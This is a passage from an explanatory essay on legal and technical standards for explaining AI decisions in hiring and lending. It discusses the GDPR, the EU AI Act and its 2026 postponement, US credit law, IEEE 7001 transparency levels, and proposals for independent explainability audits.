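Expertise matters too, but it is hard to write into a rule. In earlier experiments, explanations had a larger effect on novices' trust, both in a loan system and in charts. For *Explainable AI* (2023), Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues interviewed 18 mid-career and senior professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems. Only about half said they always wanted explanations or needed better ones than they had. They wanted to know how a system fails and misleads as much as how it works, and to be able to talk to engineers and vendors they trusted. Some needed to understand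 a system well enough to explain it to somebody else, which is a different task from deciding whether to follow it.

Sixteen of the 18 had worked in more than one role. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that it may be impractical to assign one form of explanation to each group of stakeholders, because what a person needs depends on what they are doing. This fits Patel's interviews about the Tesla crashes, in which people's jobs did not predict which of the car's actions they asked about. A recruiter who both trains colleagues and sorts CVs needs a different kind of explanation for each task. Participants at the ICO's round tables suggested offering explanations at several levels of detail and letting people choose.

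Whether an explanation is useful can also depend on when it is given. A driver who has to take over from an automated car within seconds can use a warning that there is an obstacle ahead, but not an account of how the car detected it. An investigator needs that account after a crash, so the car has to record it while driving. Leue and colleagues mention a proposal to time explanations according to how much attention the recipient can spare. Hiring is slower, so a rejected applicant can read the reasons when he likes, but a deadline for contesting the decision would be unfair if it passed before the explanation arrived.

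The ICO and the institute draw up a list of circumstances that may affect which explanation is appropriate:

- how urgent the decision is and how serious its effects are
- whether the person can change the factors behind it
- how much room there is for bias and for interpretation
- whether the data come from scientific measurement or from social life
- how much the recipient knows about the field

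The list is useful for designing an explanation, but a company can argue about every item. Counting urgency, seriousness, bias and interpretation separately makes seven items, and even with only two possible answers each, these would give 2⁷ = 128 kinds of situation. No legislator will write 128 rules, which raises the question of who should judge what each situation requires.

### What the law demands

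European law already combines fixed and tailored duties. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, people have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, which they can use to check whether a company is processing their data lawfully. One of the recitals, which guide the law's interpretation, also mentions an explanation of the decision reached and the right to challenge it. Van der Veer and colleagues noted in 2021 that recitals are not binding and that legislators had removed the right to an explanation from the binding articles.

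The EU Court of Justice has since clarified what the binding text requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The firm told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and it cited trade secrets as grounds for disclosing nothing more. An expert appointed by a court in Vienna thought she should get much more, including the mathematical formula, the values the firm had assigned to her, and a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, which would let her check whether the information was accurate.

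The Court held that a person can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to produce a result such as a credit profile. The explanation must also be concise, intelligible and easily accessible, according to the judgment as quoted by the data protection website datenschutz notizen. Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, summarizes the test as whether the person can understand which of their data the company used. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that a company that believes the information contains a trade secret must turn to an authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests.

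The words "actually applied" require every explanation to be faithful to the model, but whether it is "intelligible" depends on the reader. A clear bar chart would fail if it misdescribed the model, and a bare formula would fail for most customers because they couldn't understand it, even if it were faithful. The company also can't decide alone that its secrets outweigh the customer's interest. But the right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. If a recruiter can see the score but reads the CV and makes her own decision, the applicant may have no such right.

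The EU's AI Act partly closes this gap. Its strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, including software for hiring and for assessing creditworthiness. Article 13 requires the provider, here the vendor, to make such a system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. If a decision based on the system's output has serious adverse effects on someone, Article 86 gives that person a right to have the deployer explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. According to *EU AI Act Article 86*, an online guide for deployers, this right applies even if a human was involved in the decision.

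The Equal Credit Opportunity Act in the United States is more uniform. As van der Veer and colleagues describe it, a lender that refuses someone a loan has to give specific reasons, whether it used a simple points system or a neural network.

| Duty | Who gets the explanation | What they get | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13–15 and 22 | A person about whom a company makes a serious, fully automated decision | The procedure and principles applied to their data | Checking that the processing is lawful, contesting the decision |
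| AI Act, Article 13 | The deployer of a high-risk system | Information for interpreting and using the output | Proper use, meeting legal duties |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A person whom a decision based on such a system harms | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Exercising their rights |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | A refused borrower | Specific reasons for the refusal | Equal access to credit |

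None of these duties has users' trust as its stated purpose. The AI Act as a whole aims to promote the uptake of trustworthy AI, which is primarily about the systems and only indirectly about people's attitudes. The ICO and the institute, however, wanted their guidance for companies to foster people's trust, understanding and confidence in AI decisions. Experiments in which explanations fail to raise trust are therefore a problem for that guidance but hardly for the four legal duties. Evidence that people can't use explanations to detect or contest wrong decisions would be a problem for all of them.

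### Postponed rules and missing standards

In the summer of 2026, the European Union delayed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which is now in force. Under the amended *Article 113*, the rules, including Article 13, for high-risk systems in fields such as hiring and credit apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For high-risk AI built into products, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, an association of leasing companies.

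The amended text does not list Article 86 among the postponed parts, so the right to an explanation appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. A rejected job applicant can therefore ask the insurance company to explain the system's role, but the vendor does not yet have to supply the information the company needs to answer. A company might also argue that it owes no explanation yet because the section that defines high-risk systems is also postponed, and the courts may have to decide whether it does.

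One official reason for the delay was that technical standards, which tell providers how to comply, were not ready. Standards for explanation are hard to write. Leue and colleagues cite an analysis that found the AI Act's provisions too abstract to yield specific measures of explainability. The EU's self-assessment list for trustworthy AI is little help, since it has only two questions on the subject: whether the developers explained the system's decisions to users, and whether they continuously survey users' understanding.

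### Levels and checklists

A standard can set common questions and still allow different answers. The engineering association IEEE tried this in its transparency standard, IEEE 7001-2021. Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025), in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, describe how it distinguishes five groups: end users, the wider public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale of transparency. For end users the levels are, in brief:

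| Level | What the user gets | In the hiring system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | A score |
| 1 | General information on how the system works | A manual |
| 2 | The same in interactive form | A manual that answers questions |
| 3 | Answers to "why?" in specific cases | Reasons for each score |
| 4 | Answers to "what if?" | A tool for changing a CV and seeing the new score |
| 5 | Continuous explanations adapted to the user's needs and situation | An assistant that offers more detail when the recruiter hesitates |

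The examples in the last column are invented. A company can write "level 3 for recruiters" into a contract, and anyone can check whether the vendor has delivered it. But a higher level isn't always better. In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, people with a what-if tool and other explanations resisted wrong advice less than people who saw only the advice. The five groups also leave out the rejected applicant, who doesn't use the system and isn't really a bystander, because the decision is about him.

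Winikoff and colleagues think the standard covers explanations in too little detail, and they offer a more detailed scoresheet. It records how reliable the explanations are, what the developers did to ensure this, and whether people can find out how the system works in general and how well it works. For explanations of single outputs, it lists the types of question the system can answer, such as "why not?" and "how to be?", which asks for a counterfactual. It also records whether explanations come with an indication of confidence, and whether buyers can talk to the developers, which Hoffman and colleagues' interviewees wanted.

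The scoresheet produces no total, so a buyer compares its entries with what the people concerned need. The insurance company, for example, could require a system to answer "how to be?", because applicants will ask that question, but not require it to explain itself in terms of goals or beliefs. This lets buyers use the same form with different requirements, which a single scale does less well. Omissions are also easier to notice on the form than in a brochure, because they leave an empty box.

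Its weakness is that it mostly records what a system offers, not whether anyone understands the explanations. Two vendors could tick the same boxes even if only one's explanations were clear. Reliability is rated either "low" or "high", and a vendor who fills in the form has an interest in the answer. Winikoff and colleagues suggest checking the stated reasons by running the system on altered cases, but someone other than the vendor would have to do it.

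### Independent audits

In *Explainability Auditing for Intelligent Systems*, Langer, Baum and colleagues (2021) propose that auditors examine explanations as they examine other products, and that buyers and the public learn the result from a certificate. They argue that one discipline can't do this alone. A computer scientist can test whether an explanation is faithful, but a psychologist has to find out whether recruiters understand it and can use it under time pressure. A lawyer checks that the system complies with the law, and an ethicist asks whether the explanation lets people detect discrimination, contest decisions and hold someone responsible.

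Two of the proposed checks address the danger of convenient explanations. Auditors would check explanations for honesty, meaning whether they give people relevant information or merely steer them. They would also ask developers who gave up explainability for accuracy, or the reverse, to justify the choice. An auditor could rerun the system and expose the company that mentions only experience to applicants with a career break.

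Langer, Baum and colleagues add that independent third-party audits would help to enforce the law, because legislators could make them compulsory or reward companies that pass. In a separate set of citizens' juries on AI, run by the RSA, a British society for the arts and commerce, the participants who discussed recruitment similarly called for an external body to set and enforce guidelines for employers.

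Auditors can accept differences between explanations as long as they follow the same procedure each time. They could always ask who needs the explanation and for what, test it on such people, and check it against the system. But they still need a standard for passing. A company that writes its own requirement can set a weak one and pass by meeting it, and if auditors decide case by case, companies can look for a lenient auditor. The 2021 proposal leaves this to later work. It lists what auditors should look at but doesn't set thresholds or work out a procedure.

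A sensible rule would fix the requirements that do not depend on the reader. An explanation should be faithful and include any factor that changed the result and that the person could contest, and the company should keep the records needed to check it. Form, length and timing could vary, provided that the company tests them on the people concerned. The requirement to include contestable factors is the hardest to define, because a complex model may use hundreds of factors. A regulator could start with a short list for each field, such as age, gender, disability and career breaks for hiring.

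### Evidence that would settle how far rules can be uniform

Nobody seems to have directly compared fixed and tailored explanations across several fields. Researchers could do so using past cases from hiring, lending and medicine in which they know the correct outcome. Volunteers would play the applicant, borrower or patient. One third would get a fixed list of factors, another third an explanation chosen by the deployer, and the rest an explanation chosen by an independent body after it had interviewed real applicants, borrowers or patients. The researchers would count how many wrong decisions and how many sound ones the volunteers in each group contested.

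Suppose people contest 30 of 100 wrong decisions when explanations follow the fixed list, and about as many when an independent body or the deployer chooses the explanation. Legislators could then prescribe the list and gain comparability without making people less likely to contest wrong decisions. If the figure rises to 50 with the independent body's explanations but stays at 30 with the deployer's, explanations should differ but deployers should not choose them. If it also reaches 50 with the deployer's, the fear that deployers will choose explanations that suit themselves is exaggerated. The answer could differ between fields, which would support van der Veer and colleagues' case for separate rules. People should also contest no more of the sound decisions than before, since an explanation that makes everyone complain doesn't help them tell sound decisions from wrong ones.

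New citizens' juries could repeat the vote without assuming a trade-off between explanation and accuracy. Half of the jurors might learn that explanations do not reduce accuracy, and the other half might consider each case from the position of someone the system had judged wrongly. If most of them still saw no need for explanations in medicine, the case for different rules for different situations would be much stronger.

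A standard also has to give the same result whoever applies it. To test this, two teams of auditors could independently assess the same 20 systems. If each team passed half of them at random, they would agree on about 10, so agreement on 12 would be only weak evidence that the standard is consistent, while agreement on 18 would be strong evidence. Regulators could repeat the test with systems from several fields to find which requirements the teams disagree about, since a common standard can't yet cover those. The comparison would be small enough to finish before the AI Act's postponed rules apply in December 2027.
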